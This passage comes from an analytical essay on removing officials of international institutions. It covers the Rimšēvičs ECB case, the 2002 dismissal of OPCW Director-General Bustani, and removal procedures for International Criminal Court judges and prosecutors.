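Kokott shared the concern about delay, because a corrupt governor who stayed in office until found guilty could keep taking part in decisions and seeing confidential information. She regarded this as a serious threat to the ECB. But investigators would find it difficult to meet her requirement of a firm conviction in the first week of a case, and the requirement would also bring the Court close to deciding whether the governor had committed the crime.

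The judges' test is vague. They did not say whether one witness would be enough, or whether a country needs documents or recordings to support a witness's story. They did not have to decide this because Latvia had given them no evidence.

### The 44 documents

Latvia sent no evidence with its written arguments and maintained that its criminal procedure law made the investigation file confidential. At the hearing on 25 September 2018, the Court asked for the documents that justified the ban and gave Latvia eight days to send them. Kokott records that the Court also advised Latvia to choose the documents with great care.

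A week later Latvia sent the Court 44 documents, about 270 pages in total. They included the decisions to treat Rimšēvičs as a suspect and to charge him, translation requests, a translator's note, and letters between KNAB, the Bank of Latvia, the ECB and German authorities. Some of the longer documents appeared twice or in several languages. Latvia did not send any of the evidence against the governor that KNAB had listed in its decision of 19 February: audio recordings, transcripts of telephone calls, witness statements, seized objects and inspection records.

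The Court therefore had detailed descriptions of the accusation but nothing to help it check whether the accusation was true. Kokott refused to accept the facts on the word of KNAB or the prosecutors, because they lacked a court's independence and had not heard both sides. She did not think the Riga judge's decision of 27 February established the facts either, because the judge had considered whether the restrictions were appropriate for the alleged offence without assessing the evidence for it. Rimšēvičs said he had still not seen any such evidence, and Latvia did not contradict him.

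Confidentiality was a weak reason for withholding the file from the Court. Kokott argued that Latvian law, read in the light of EU law, allowed the Court to see it. The Court had told Latvia at the hearing that, in exceptional cases, judges could examine evidence without showing it to the other side. The ECB had offered to waive its right to see confidential material, but Latvia did not ask for confidential treatment.

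Latvia tried to send more evidence after Kokott's opinion came out in December. In a letter the Court received on 8 January 2019, it offered further documents "within a reasonable time", and on 30 January it repeated the offer and asked the Court to reopen the hearing. The judges refused because Latvia had not explained the delay, as the Court's rules require, or indicated specifically what the documents contained.

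The judges concluded that Latvia had not established sufficient indications of serious misconduct. The Reuters report quoted the Court as finding that Latvia had not produced the "slightest evidence" of corruption, but the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court annuls the decision suspending the Governor of the Central Bank* (2019) attributes that phrase to Rimšēvičs and the ECB. The judges ruled only on what Latvia had given them, not on what KNAB might have in its files.

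### What the Court annulled and what it left in place

The Court annulled only the part of KNAB's decision that barred Rimšēvičs from performing his duties as governor. The judgment did not affect the bail, the other restrictions, the criminal investigation or the charges, which prosecutors had brought in June 2018.

Smits writes that the Court and Kokott emphasised that they were not convinced of the governor's guilt, and that the Latvian authorities had acted without sufficiently strong indications. This slightly overstates the judgment, because the judges expressly declined to rule on his guilt and could not know how strong KNAB's evidence had been in February 2018.

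Rimšēvičs returned to work. The ECB again listed him as voting on the Governing Council in person, until the rotation of votes among governors left him without a vote near the end of his term. By then his trial had opened, in November 2019. His term ended in December 2019, and Mārtiņš Kazaks succeeded him.

### The 2021 ruling on immunity

The trial stopped almost as soon as it had started. As a member of an ECB body, Rimšēvičs could claim the immunity that EU officials have, and in December 2019 the Latvian court decided to ask the Court of Justice how far that immunity went. The Court of Justice answered on 30 November 2021, in Case C-3/20.

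The judges held that the immunity covers only acts that an official performs as part of the EU's work, because it exists to protect the EU's independence. National prosecutors, or the national court once it has the case, can decide for themselves that an alleged offence clearly had nothing to do with a governor's ECB duties. If they have any doubt, they must ask the ECB and follow its opinion. Only the ECB can decide whether to waive the immunity, and the Court of Justice can review that decision.

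Even where immunity applies, investigators can still gather evidence and serve an indictment. The judges feared that a broader rule would make EU officials "virtually exempt from criminal liability". They also wanted to avoid the delays of making prosecutors request a waiver before starting every case. Central Banking's *Former Latvian governor must face prosecution, court rules* reported the ruling as a defeat for Rimšēvičs, whose lawyers had argued that he was immune for what he did in office.

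A governor's immunity and the protection against removal are therefore separate. Kokott had already argued in 2018 that a country with enough evidence could relieve a governor from office under Article 14.2 without a waiver of immunity. Under the 2021 ruling, a country can also often prosecute a governor without the ECB's permission. Governments can still put pressure on a governor this way, because an arrest can damage the governor's reputation even if the governor keeps the job.

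Rimšēvičs made a similar complaint to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is not an EU court. He argued that Latvian authorities used short arrests in prominent cases to settle political issues and push people out of public life. The court found no evidence of this in his case. In November 2022 it ruled that KNAB had arrested him lawfully and on reasonable suspicion, and that his detention for about 46 hours was not arbitrary. A year later the court closed a separate case in which he accused senior officials of violating the presumption of innocence, according to The Baltic Times' *ECHR throws out former Bank of Latvia governor's case against Latvia* (2023).

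### The conviction

On 20 December 2023, four years after Rimšēvičs's term expired, a district court in Jūrmala found him guilty and sentenced him to six years in prison. The court also banned him from public office for five years and confiscated about €25,000 and several properties (Central Banking, *Latvian ex-governor Rimšēvičs sentenced to six years in prison*). He and his co-defendant, the businessman Māris Martinsons, had denied guilt (The Baltic Times, *First instance court slaps real jail term on former central bank president*, 2023).

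Both men appealed. On 1 September 2026 the Riga Regional Court upheld the verdict. Daily Baltic's *Appeals court upholds prison sentences in Rimšēvičs bribery case* (2026) lists a holiday in Kamchatka and money among the alleged bribes. Rimšēvičs still denies the charges. LA.LV's *Apgabaltiesa negroza pirmās instances spriedumu bijušā Latvijas Bankas prezidenta Rimšēviča* reported that, in his closing words to the appeal court, he said nobody had proved when, where, how or for what the bribes were paid, or how much.

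### Was the Court wrong in 2019?

If the Latvian courts are right, the 2019 judgment allowed a corrupt governor to run a euro country's central bank for almost ten more months and regain his seat on the Governing Council. This is a drawback of the judgment, and it is what Kokott had feared might happen if a guilty governor stayed in office.

The governor's later conviction does not show that the Court of Justice decided the case badly, because the conviction rests on evidence that only the Latvian courts heard. The Court of Justice had to decide whether the evidence before it justified the ban, and Latvia had given it none. A court that approved a ban on that basis would also have to approve one against an honest governor, because a government can always produce papers that repeat its own accusation.

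The Strasbourg case strongly supports this defence. Latvia sent the European Court of Human Rights copies of the two written statements from February 2018, and the court relied mainly on them in finding a reasonable suspicion. The court itself noted the contrast with the evidence in the Luxembourg case. KNAB had received both statements four days before it imposed the ban, so Latvia could have sent them to the Court of Justice at any point in the proceedings. It is not clear why it did not.

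The statements would probably have given Latvia a good chance of keeping the ban, since two people claimed to have paid for the alleged benefits. But reasonable suspicion is a low threshold. It can justify an arrest of less than two days, but the Court of Justice might have required more before approving a ban of up to 22 months. Both witnesses came from a bank that had lost its licence, and nobody had explained to the Strasbourg judges why the witnesses had waited years to come forward. Rimšēvičs also claimed that the authorities had closed a criminal investigation into an accuser in exchange for the accusation, according to Courthouse News. KNAB's recordings might have settled such doubts, but Latvia did not disclose their content in Strasbourg either.

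The Court's refusal to reopen the hearing in early 2019 is the hardest part of the judgment to defend. The Court can request documents and hear witnesses on its own initiative. Advocate General Kokott thought it did not have to when Latvia had not suggested that this would help, but by January Latvia was at least offering documents, however vaguely. A final deadline of two weeks might have produced the statements. But Rimšēvičs had already lost almost a year of a six-year term, and governments would have less reason to bring their evidence early if they could always add it after seeing the Advocate General's opinion. The judgment also does not seem to have prevented Latvia from imposing a new ban with proper evidence, and there is no sign that Latvia tried.

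The conviction is a better argument against requiring a criminal verdict before barring a governor from work. Latvia's own dismissal law required a conviction that had taken effect, and the ECB wanted a conviction except in unusual circumstances. The first verdict came almost six years after the arrest, so a strict version of either rule would have kept Rimšēvičs in office for his whole term, however good KNAB's evidence was. Under the Court's test, Latvia could have kept him out from the start by showing the judges enough of its evidence.

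## The case for removal by member states, and the chemical weapons inspectorate in 2002

The EU Court of Justice asked whether Latvia had evidence of misconduct, not whether the Bank of Latvia would be better off under another governor, which judges have no good way to decide. Supporters of removal by member states think an official's ability to lead often matters more than proof of misconduct, and that the organisation's member governments should judge that ability.

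### Why governments claim the decision

The simplest version of the argument for removal by member states treats them as owners. Mahley (2002), in *Statement by Ambassador Donald A. Mahley*, made this argument to the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks that states keep the global ban on these weapons. He was representing the United States, and spoke the day after the members had dismissed the OPCW's Director-General. He compared the conference of all member states to shareholders, the smaller Executive Council to a board of directors, and the Director-General to a chief executive, whom the members appoint and who "serves at their pleasure". He thought a Director-General should have room to manage and should promote the treaty energetically, but should not act alone on controversial issues or surprise the members.

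The comparison with a company works reasonably well for budgets and hiring, but not for inspections. OPCW inspectors visit weapons sites and chemical plants in the states that vote on their director-general, whereas a chief executive does not normally inspect the shareholders. Shareholders also vote in proportion to what they own, while each OPCW member has one vote whatever it pays. A large contributor that wants more influence therefore has to get it some other way, for example by threatening not to pay.

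A better argument is that an inspectorate depends on its members. It has no police force and relies on governments for access, information and money, so its work suffers if the most important governments stop trusting its head, whoever is to blame. A court can rule that their distrust is unfair, but it cannot make them trust the official again. Judges also do not have to run the organisation afterwards, whereas governments have to live with the result, and their parliaments can make them explain it. British ministers had to do this in May 2002, when a member of parliament asked what they had said to the OPCW's head and when. Their answers are in Hansard (2002), the official record of the British Parliament.

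### Unfit without proof of guilt

In 2026 the member states of the International Criminal Court prepared to vote on removing its Prosecutor, Karim Khan, over allegations of sexual misconduct, which he denied. Two commentaries from that debate argue that governments should judge an official's fitness for office separately from the question of guilt.

Just Security's *Before the Assembly* treats removal as a decision about whether the institution can function, closer to an impeachment vote than to a disciplinary hearing. On this view, governments should consider the whole record, including the alleged conduct, its effects on staff and on trust in the organisation, and the official's behaviour since the accusation. The paper's writers know of no country that decides whether to keep a national prosecutor or a senior civil servant solely on whether the original allegation could be proved to a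 criminal standard. They disclosed long ties to the Court, including work in the Prosecutor's office and for the US government.

In *Institutional Protection and Investigative Failure*, Karnavas, a defence lawyer at international criminal courts, separates confidence from misconduct more sharply. He thinks members may ask whether a Prosecutor still has the confidence needed to lead, even if the evidence of misconduct falls short. If two-thirds of the Court's 125 members wanted a change, he would consider their decision a legitimate judgment about the institution's future, even without a finding of wrongdoing.

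The argument is strongest when the facts are hard to prove. Harassment often has no witnesses, so even after an investigation, governments may think that an official probably did it but be unable to establish it beyond doubt. Courts need that much certainty before they send someone to prison. If governments needed the same certainty before replacing the head of an organisation, staff might have to keep working for someone they have good reason to fear.

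This argument also has a legal weakness, which its supporters partly concede. Karnavas places institutional confidence outside the Court's formal legal framework, and the Just Security writers accept that the Court's treaty allows removal only on the grounds it lists. Governments bound by such a treaty must therefore show that whatever destroyed their confidence in an official also falls under one of those grounds.

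A more serious problem is that even a false accusation can make an official look unfit. The Just Security commentary counts Khan's long absence from work, his suspension and his conflicts with governments and campaign groups as reasons against his return. Some of this would follow almost any serious accusation. A government with a grudge against an inspector could make an accusation, press for a suspension, and then complain that the inspector was not at work. In answer, the commentary proposes that states set up an independent body in advance to handle complaints. It also argues that keeping an unfit official just to avoid a bad precedent would harm the independence this was supposed to protect. Karnavas wants independent judges to hear witnesses and let both sides question them. Neither commentary therefore recommends what happened at the OPCW in 2002, when member states voted on complaints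 that nobody independent had examined.

### The American complaints against Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first Director-General in May 1997, just after the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force. In May 2000, a year before his first term was due to end, the members renewed it by acclamation until May 2005. Bustani said that the United States had proposed the early renewal. The OPCW later told the ILO Administrative Tribunal that some members already had doubts about his management and had agreed only because there was no other candidate.

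In January 2002 the United States asked Brazil to recall Bustani. On 28 February it asked him directly to resign, and in March it circulated a list of about 30 complaints. *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) describes the main ones. The United States accused Bustani of managing money badly, undermining the Executive Council, and threatening punitive inspections of industrial sites in five countries that had complained to him. It also objected to his wanting the OPCW to have a role in Iraq and in responding to chemical terrorism. A US official told Brugger that the last straw was Bustani's attempt to remove his Australian deputy, John Gee.

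Bustani's answers fill much of OPCW's *Information Relevant to Item 3 of the Provisional Agenda* (2002). He wrote that auditors had found no financial mismanagement, and that the organisation's chief financial and administrative officers had all been Americans nominated by Washington. In his view, the trouble came from budgets that were too small and members that paid late, including the United States. He said he could not have singled out anyone's factories, because every inspection plan needed the signatures of four senior officials.

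Each side was partly right about the OPCW's finances. GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (2002), a report by the US Congress's auditors, concluded that the OPCW had never based its budgets on accurate forecasts. The budgets counted on dues from 30 states that had not paid for at least two years, overestimated what the OPCW would collect for inspecting weapons sites, and, from 2000, underestimated staff costs. The organisation overspent by more than $2.8 million in 2000 and completed only 200 of the 293 inspections it had planned for 2001. Its external auditor and financial advisers had been asking for more realistic budgets since 1998. These findings are hard to reconcile with Bustani's flat statement that there was no mismanagement at the OPCW.

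The members were also at fault. The secretariat needed their approval to leave unpaid dues out of the budget. In June 2002 states with chemical weapons facilities owed more than $2 million for past inspections, including $1.4 million owed by the United States. GAO had planned a full review of the OPCW's management, but OPCW and State Department officials restricted its access, so it could not assess the complaints about how Bustani treated staff and governments.

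The British record undermines Bustani's claim that the criticism surprised him. According to Hansard, the British ambassador and other major contributors visited him in February 2001 to object to heavy cuts in inspections. In April 2001 contributors visited again to ask for tighter financial controls, a revised budget and more cooperation. But in May 2001 the US representative publicly thanked Bustani for his "tireless work". He could reasonably have taken the complaints for ordinary disagreements about money.

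### Iraq and the question of motive

Critics of the United States thought its real concern was Iraq, which had kept UN weapons inspectors out since 1998. Bustani wanted Iraq to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have required it to admit OPCW inspectors. He told members that the UN Security Council had called on Iraq to join, and suggested to the Council that OPCW involvement could break the deadlock over inspections. The journalist George Monbiot argued in a British newspaper that removing Bustani would close off the peaceful ways of dealing with any chemical weapons in Iraq and so help make war the only option.

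Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002) records several replies. Asked whether the campaign had anything to do with Iraq, the State Department's spokesman talked only about good management. An unnamed American official called it "silly" to think that Bustani alone stood in the way of an invasion. Trevor Findlay, who ran VERTIC, a London research group on treaty verification, considered Monbiot's account one-sided. He thought the Americans had been clumsy and were partly responsible for the OPCW's condition, but that the organisation's management and transparency needed much improvement.

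Iraq was certainly one of the American grievances. Washington's own list included the charges that Bustani had offered inspectors for Iraq against members' wishes and had intruded on the Security Council's business. This does not show that Iraq was the main reason for wanting him out. The contributors' complaints about money went back to early 2001, and Britain and others had made them too. But those complaints do not explain why, in February 2002, Washington wanted him gone within 30 days when he had three years left in his term.

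Bustani suggested that his insistence on inspecting all countries equally was a further motive for removing him. He told a Brazilian newspaper that Americans were not used to inspections of their companies. He also told the members, in OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002), that one state, which he did not name, had tried to make him hand over a copy of every inspection report. If this is true, it is the kind of pressure a fixed term should protect an inspector from.

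The United States replied with its own accusation. Acronym Institute's *Statements to CWC Special Session, April 21* reproduces a speech in which Mahley read from a document dated 5 April. Mahley said it contained an offer to replace Gee with an American of Washington's choice if the United States helped avoid a special session on Bustani's future, and that his government had flatly refused. The next day, in a second *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session*, Bustani denied knowing anything about the document and said his secretariat had not prepared it.

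No independent party examined the document before the vote. If it was genuine, it helps the American case against Bustani but weakens the case for removal by member states. It would mean that the threat of dismissal had led the head of an inspectorate to offer a senior job to the government threatening him. Supporters of removal by a court predict this kind of bargain.

### From a failed motion to a dismissal

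The United States first went to the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council, where in March 2002 it proposed a motion of no confidence that invited Bustani to announce his resignation by the end of the month. Seventeen members voted for the motion, five voted against and 18 abstained. The motion failed because it needed the votes of two-thirds of all members, or 28. The Council could not have dismissed Bustani even if the motion had passed. The State Department nevertheless argued that the vote proved he could no longer lead. Bustani pointed out that most of the Council had declined to support the motion.

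Washington then asked for a special session of the Conference, in which every member has a vote. On 9 April the OPCW announced that the required one third of members had agreed (OPCW, 2002). The members met twelve days later for the first special session in the organisation's history.

Under the treaty, the Conference appoints the Director-General on the Council's recommendation for a four-year term, renewable once, but the treaty has no clause on dismissal. In OPCW's *Note by the Director-General Forwarding the Legal Adviser's Opinion* (2002), the organisation's legal adviser concluded that the members could not remove Bustani before his term ended. The adviser reasoned that the Conference had been free not to renew his appointment in 2000 and had chosen to renew it. The adviser also relied on the clauses that forbid governments to instruct the Director-General or try to influence how he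 does the job.

The 25 states that sponsored the dismissal, including the United States, relied on a more general clause, which allows the Conference to decide any matter within the scope of the treaty. Their motion, in OPCW's *Draft Decision Under Item Three of the Provisional Agenda* (2002), names no act of misconduct. The only reason it gives is that "lack of confidence" in Bustani endangered the organisation and the treaty.

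Bustani had offered to let any independent body investigate him, including one arranged by the UN Secretary-General, but by his account the United States refused. In his speech to the special session, Mahley accused Bustani of destroying staff morale and treating the Council with disdain, but said he would not go into detail about particular cases. Some delegations reportedly booed him for this. Mahley also insisted that the United States was not trying to set a precedent for other organisations.

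The members were also under financial pressure. The United States' share of the OPCW's 2002 budget was 22%, or about €12 million, and it had so far paid half. Bustani said that Washington had threatened to withhold its contribution unless he left. An OPCW official told Brugger that the threats were implicit. Bustani urged the Conference to treat the missing €6 million as a fair price for the organisation's independence, and warned that the OPCW would be short of money the following year whoever led it.

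The members voted by roll call on 22 April, after a day's delay for a last attempt at consensus. OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002) lists 48 states in favour, seven against and 43 abstaining. Belarus, Brazil, China, Cuba, Iran, Mexico and Russia voted against. The dismissal took effect immediately, a month after the United States had requested the session. By comparison, the EU Court of Justice took 31 months to decide the Pinxten case.

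### What 48 votes show

Defenders of the dismissal can reply that the membership made the decision, not one government. Of the 55 states that voted for or against, 87% voted to remove Bustani, far more than the two-thirds the rules required. The supporters included Botswana, India, Nigeria and Switzerland as well as close American allies. They voted openly, so their citizens and the other members could see their choice.

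The abstentions make this majority much less impressive. The Conference counts only votes for and against, whereas the Council measures support against its whole membership. In March, 77% of the votes cast in the Council supported the motion, so it would have passed under the Conference's rule. The OPCW had 145 members in April 2002. Bustani would have survived under several other common rules.

| Rule | Votes needed to remove | Result with 48 in favour |
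|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of votes for and against (the Conference's rule) | 37 of 55 | Removed |
| More than half of states answering the roll call, including abstainers | 50 of 98 | Stays |
| More than half of all members | 73 of 145 | Stays |
| Two-thirds of all members (the Council's rule) | 97 of 145 | Stays |

Many members took no part in the vote. The official report lists 113 states at the session, but only 100 in the record of the vote, two of them as absent. The other 13 included Moldova, which had co-sponsored the motion. Associated Press (2002) reported that not every member was eligible to vote, and under the treaty, states that fall too far behind on their dues lose their vote. Some states reportedly paid their arrears in the last days or hours before the vote. Brazilian newspapers alleged that Washington had covered the dues of some of these states in return for their support,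 which the State Department denied.

The 43 states that abstained, including France, Argentina and South Africa, should not be counted as Bustani's supporters. On 2 April he had written to the foreign ministers of states outside the Council, explaining that an abstention would help the motion and that governments that wanted him to stay needed to vote against it. If 18 of the abstainers had voted against it, he would have kept his job.

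Most plausibly, many governments did not want to dismiss Bustani but were unwilling to risk a quarrel with the United States and a budget shortfall to defend him. That is enough to show that he would have had trouble leading the OPCW, but not that most members had lost confidence in him, which was the only ground the motion gave. Only a third of members voted for it. A rule requiring a majority of all members, like the International Criminal Court's rule for removing its Prosecutor, would have forced the United States to persuade another 25 governments.

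The vote is further weakened as evidence because states did not have to give their reasons. A state could vote yes because it thought Bustani a poor manager, disliked his ideas about Iraq, or feared for the budget. Supporters of political removal want governments to answer for their judgment of an official, but a parliament cannot easily question that judgment when its government has given no specific reason for it.

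Defenders can also point to what happened after Bustani's removal. The State Department paid for a budget consultant and considered paying some inspection costs in advance. In September, the new Director-General told the Council that he wanted to rebuild confidence between the secretariat and the member states, according to the Acronym Institute's *Thirtieth Session of OPCW Executive Council, September 10-13* (2002). Relations with the United States, the largest contributor, probably improved. But the United States could have offered the same help while Bustani was in charge, so the improvement is weak evidence that he had been the obstacle. In October, GAO found that the OPCW still had no comprehensive plan to fix its budgeting.

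### ILO Judgment No. 2232

Bustani filed his complaint with the ILO Administrative Tribunal on 19 July 2002. He asked the judges to annul the dismissal and award him his pay for the rest of the term. He also asked for €1 million for the distress it had caused, and promised to give that money to the OPCW's programme of technical assistance for developing countries.

The judges agreed to hear the case, rejecting the OPCW's objections that its head was not a staff member and that the vote was political. On the first objection, they relied on the treaty, which gives "the Director-General, the inspectors and the other members of the staff" the same duty not to take instructions from governments.

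On the second point, the OPCW cited an earlier case in which the tribunal had refused to review a resolution by the highest body of the International Telecommunication Union. The judges held that the earlier ruling did not apply because Bustani's dismissal concerned one person's appointment.

The judges rejected part of Bustani's case against his dismissal, finding that the members had called the special session correctly and that the Conference had broad powers under the treaty. But they objected to how the Conference had used those powers and called its reasons "extremely vague". They assumed that most of the 48 states had accepted the American charges, but the decision referred only to a lack of confidence.

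The judges also objected that a power to dismiss at will exposes officials to pressure. They described early dismissal, even for grave misconduct, as "punitive in nature", so they required a hearing before an independent body first. Bustani had been able to speak to the Conference before it voted, but the judges did not accept this as a procedural guarantee. They found that the dismissal breached his contract and the general principles of international civil service law.

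The tribunal's ruling conflicts with the view in Just Security that removing an official is not a punishment. If the tribunal is right, governments must give the official a fair hearing even if they describe the dismissal as a judgment about the institution. Supporters of political removal can answer that the OPCW's treaty did not mention dismissal, whereas the International Criminal Court's treaty expressly gives the decision to states. That distinction is fair, and states drafting a new treaty could use it. But the tribunal's concern about pressure would apply just as much to a head whom governments could lawfully dismiss at will.

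The judges did not decide why the United States had wanted Bustani removed. He had argued that the Conference misused its authority by giving in to an American threat to withhold money, but the judges did not need to examine this argument because they had found the dismissal unlawful on other grounds. They did write that the Conference had "felt bound" to dismiss him at the insistent request of the United States.

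*Casenote*, a commentary on the judgment, raises the question of whether a court for employment disputes had reviewed a political body's decision. It notes that the head of an international organisation is an employee but also has another role. The outcome partly respected that difference, because the judges compensated Bustani as an employee and the members kept the Director-General they had since chosen.

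### Why Bustani did not return

When the tribunal delivered its judgment on 16 July 2003, Bustani's successor had been in office for almost a year. The Conference had planned to choose a successor by 10 June 2002, but the Council did not agree on a name until mid-July. On 25 July, six days after Bustani took his case to the tribunal, the members appointed Rogelio Pfirter, an Argentine diplomat, for four years.

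Bustani had said on the day of the vote that he was returning to Brazil's foreign service, and he did not ask for reinstatement. A request would have had little chance, because he would have had to displace a Director-General whom the members had appointed by acclamation and then work with the 48 governments that had voted him out. The judgment cancelled the dismissal in law, but it did not return him to office or undo any effect his removal had on the inspectors.

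It also cost the members little. Before the vote, three ambassadors had estimated that ending Bustani's appointment would cost €217,335.12. The tribunal awarded him more than that in remaining pay, damages and costs, although the judges deducted what he had already received on leaving. OPCW's *Terms of Appointment of the Director-General* (2002) set Pfirter's net base salary at about $143,000 a year. If Bustani's was similar, the whole award was roughly half a million dollars before allowances, or about 1% of the OPCW's annual budget. The American share would have been around $110,000, which is unlikely to deter a government prepared to risk a funding crisis to remove an inspector.

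## The case for dividing the decision between judges and states

Bustani won in court partly because governments had voted on accusations that no independent body had examined. Under a divided procedure, governments would still have voted, but only after judges, or people with similar training, had examined the accusations. Judges know how to test evidence and should have nothing to gain from the result, while member states granted the term and have the authority to end it. On this view, an official should be removed early only if both the judges and the member states agree.

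In *The Institutional Process against the Prosecutor* (2026), Einarsen, a Norwegian law professor and former appeal judge, applies this reasoning to the International Criminal Court. He doubts that diplomats are better than professional investigators and lawyers at finding the truth when no single piece of evidence is conclusive. He also points out that diplomats depend on their governments, which may want an official removed for reasons unrelated to the accusation.

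Requiring both judges and states to agree protects innocent officials, but it also keeps some guilty ones in office. If each body wrongly condemned one innocent official in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, the two together would remove only one in a hundred. But if each correctly condemned eight guilty officials in ten, the two together would remove only 64 in a hundred. These numbers are invented, and in practice the mistakes would be related, because states usually work from the same investigation file as the judges and can be misled by the same weaknesses in it. A second vote would therefore protect fewer innocent officials, and keep fewer guilty ones in office, than this example suggests.

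The order of the two decisions matters too. If judges decide first and can stop the case, a government's threat to call a vote is weaker, for the same reason as under judicial removal. If states decide first, as at the OPCW, the official has already left by the time judges look at the evidence.

### Who can remove whom at the International Criminal Court

The Court's founding treaty, the *Rome Statute*, divides the removal decision between judges and member states when the official is a judge, but not when the official is the Prosecutor. Article 46 lists the same grounds for removing all the senior officials: serious misconduct, a serious breach of duty, or inability to do the job. Who has to agree to the removal depends on the office. The table gives the votes needed with 125 member states and 18 judges.

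| Official | Who must recommend removal | Who decides | Votes needed to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Two-thirds of the other judges (12 of 17) | Member states | Two-thirds of all states (84 of 125) |
| Prosecutor | Nobody | Member states | More than half of all states (63 of 125) |
| Deputy Prosecutor | The Prosecutor | Member states | More than half of all states (63 of 125) |
| Registrar, who runs the administration | Nobody | Judges | More than half of the judges (10 of 18) |

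Judges have by far the most protection. Six of the other 17 judges, or 42 states, can prevent a judge's removal by withholding their support. The required majorities are shares of all members, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The states do not have to follow the judges' recommendation to remove a colleague, but Einarsen notes that they cannot remove a judge without it.

The treaty requires no recommendation before the Prosecutor is removed, and removal takes 63 votes, the same number as election. Einarsen argues that the Prosecutor should have the same safeguards as a judge, or similar ones. He considers the Prosecutor more important to the Court than any single judge, because without an independent Prosecutor, justice becomes selective.

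One could reasonably object to removing the Prosecutor under exactly the same rule as judges, because the Court's judges rule on the Prosecutor's requests for arrest warrants and decide the Prosecutor's cases. If they also controlled whether the Prosecutor stayed in office, a Prosecutor might hesitate to challenge their rulings, and defendants might doubt that the judges were neutral. This is a reason to use judges from outside the Court, but not a good reason to exclude judges altogether.

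The rule for a Deputy Prosecutor also divides the decision, but the first step belongs to the deputy's superior, the Prosecutor. Governments can remove a deputy only if the Prosecutor recommends it. This protects the office from outside pressure, but it also lets the Prosecutor shield a guilty deputy by making no recommendation.

The judges elect and remove the Registrar, and states have no vote. At some other courts, only a judge's colleagues can remove that judge. The International Court of Justice requires the other judges to be unanimous, and the European Court of Human Rights requires two-thirds of them to agree.

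ICC member states vote by secret ballot, unlike the OPCW's members in 2002. A secret ballot makes it harder for a powerful state to punish a weaker one for its vote, but also harder for citizens to find out how their own government voted.

### What counts as serious misconduct

The International Criminal Court's *Rules of Procedure and Evidence* define the grounds, mostly by the harm that the conduct causes or is likely to cause:

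- **Serious misconduct** on duty is conduct incompatible with the official's functions that seriously harms the administration of justice or the Court's internal functioning. Off duty, it is grave conduct that seriously harms the Court's standing.
- **Serious breach of duty** means gross negligence, or knowingly acting against the duties of the office. An example is a judge who stays on a case despite knowing of a reason to step aside.
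- **Less serious misconduct** causes the same kinds of harm to a lesser degree.

Less serious misconduct falls under Article 47, which allows a reprimand or a fine of up to six months' salary, but not removal. For the Prosecutor, the Bureau chooses the penalty by an absolute majority, or 11 of its 21 members. Removal takes effect at once, and the official can take no further part even in unfinished cases. There is no penalty between a fine and removal, so states that consider a fine too lenient must either remove the official or accept the fine.

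These definitions make it harder to separate the judges' work from the states'. Judges are clearly better placed to decide questions of fact, such as what happened in a hotel room or an office. But whether the Court's standing has suffered serious harm depends partly on how governments and the public react, and governments can reasonably claim to know more about that than judges do. Governments can also cause some of the harm themselves by denouncing the official. A divided procedure therefore needs a clear rule on who decides whether proven conduct is serious, and the ICC's procedure for its Prosecutor lacks one that everybody accepts.

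### The complaint against the first Prosecutor

Under the Court's original rules, complaints against the Prosecutor went first to the Court's Presidency, which consists of three judges. With the help of other judges, the Presidency set aside complaints that were anonymous or "manifestly unfounded" and passed on the rest. Governments therefore considered only complaints that judges had not set aside.

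The procedure faced a serious test in 2006, when a public information adviser in the office of Luis Moreno-Ocampo, the first Prosecutor, asked for Moreno-Ocampo's removal. On 20 October, the adviser alleged that Moreno-Ocampo had taken a journalist's car keys during an official trip to South Africa and refused to return them until she agreed to sex. The adviser's evidence included a recording of a telephone call between the journalist and one of his colleagues. The ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2757* records these events because the adviser later sued the Court.

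Three ICC judges interviewed the journalist and the Prosecutor separately, and both unambiguously denied the allegation. On the judges' unanimous advice, the Presidency set the complaint aside as manifestly unfounded on 8 December, seven weeks after receiving it. No government had voted or made a public statement, and the Prosecutor had not spent months under suspicion. Supporters of a divided procedure can cite the case as evidence that judges can quickly dispose of an accusation that the alleged victim denies.

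The adviser was treated much worse. In January 2007 the Court suspended him over how he had obtained his evidence. In April the Prosecutor dismissed him on a different charge, falsely and maliciously accusing the Prosecutor of rape. The Court's Disciplinary Advisory Board, which reviews staff cases, unanimously recommended cancelling the dismissal. It found no proof of malice and thought the Prosecutor should not have taken part in the decision. In July the Prosecutor confirmed the dismissal anyway.

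The ILO tribunal set the dismissal aside in July 2008. It held that the adviser had reasonable grounds to believe what he had written, a finding compatible with the judges' rejection of his complaint. The tribunal did not find that the dismissal was a reprisal, because the charge had come from an outside legal consultant. But the Prosecutor had a direct personal interest in showing that the complaint was false and malicious, and could have delegated the decision to someone else. The tribunal ordered the Court to pay the adviser two years' salary and allowances, €25,000 for the harm done to him, and what he would have earned to the end of his contract.

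The case suggests that judges can protect an official from a weak accusation while leaving the accuser unprotected. Moreno-Ocampo remained in charge of the office throughout and could dismiss its staff. A rule barring an accused official from making decisions about the complainant would have prevented the conflict of interest without a suspension.

The screening had other weaknesses. The adviser said the panel rejected his complaint without giving him a chance to respond, and the Court opposed giving him the panel's report. The three judges also belonged to the court where the Prosecutor was bringing his first case, so an outsider could suspect them of protecting a colleague or the Court's reputation, though nothing in the tribunal's judgment shows that they did.

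The judges later lost this task. The member states had created the Independent Oversight Mechanism (IOM), a small office that investigates misconduct at the Court. According to the Assembly of States Parties, the IOM's then head, Ian Fuller, suggested in October 2017 changing the rule on complaints to fit the office's mandate. Under the rewritten rule, the IOM investigated and sent its results and recommendations to the body responsible for deciding. In a case against the Prosecutor, the IOM's professional staff therefore handled the facts and governments handled everything else, without any judges involved.

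### The amendments of December 2025

Independent experts who reviewed the Court in 2020 recommended special panels for complaints against elected officials (recommendation 108). Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, calls these "ad hoc investigative panels". The states chose weaker panels. According to FIDH, they considered panels that could supervise or even replace the IOM, but settled on ones that only give advice once an investigation is over.

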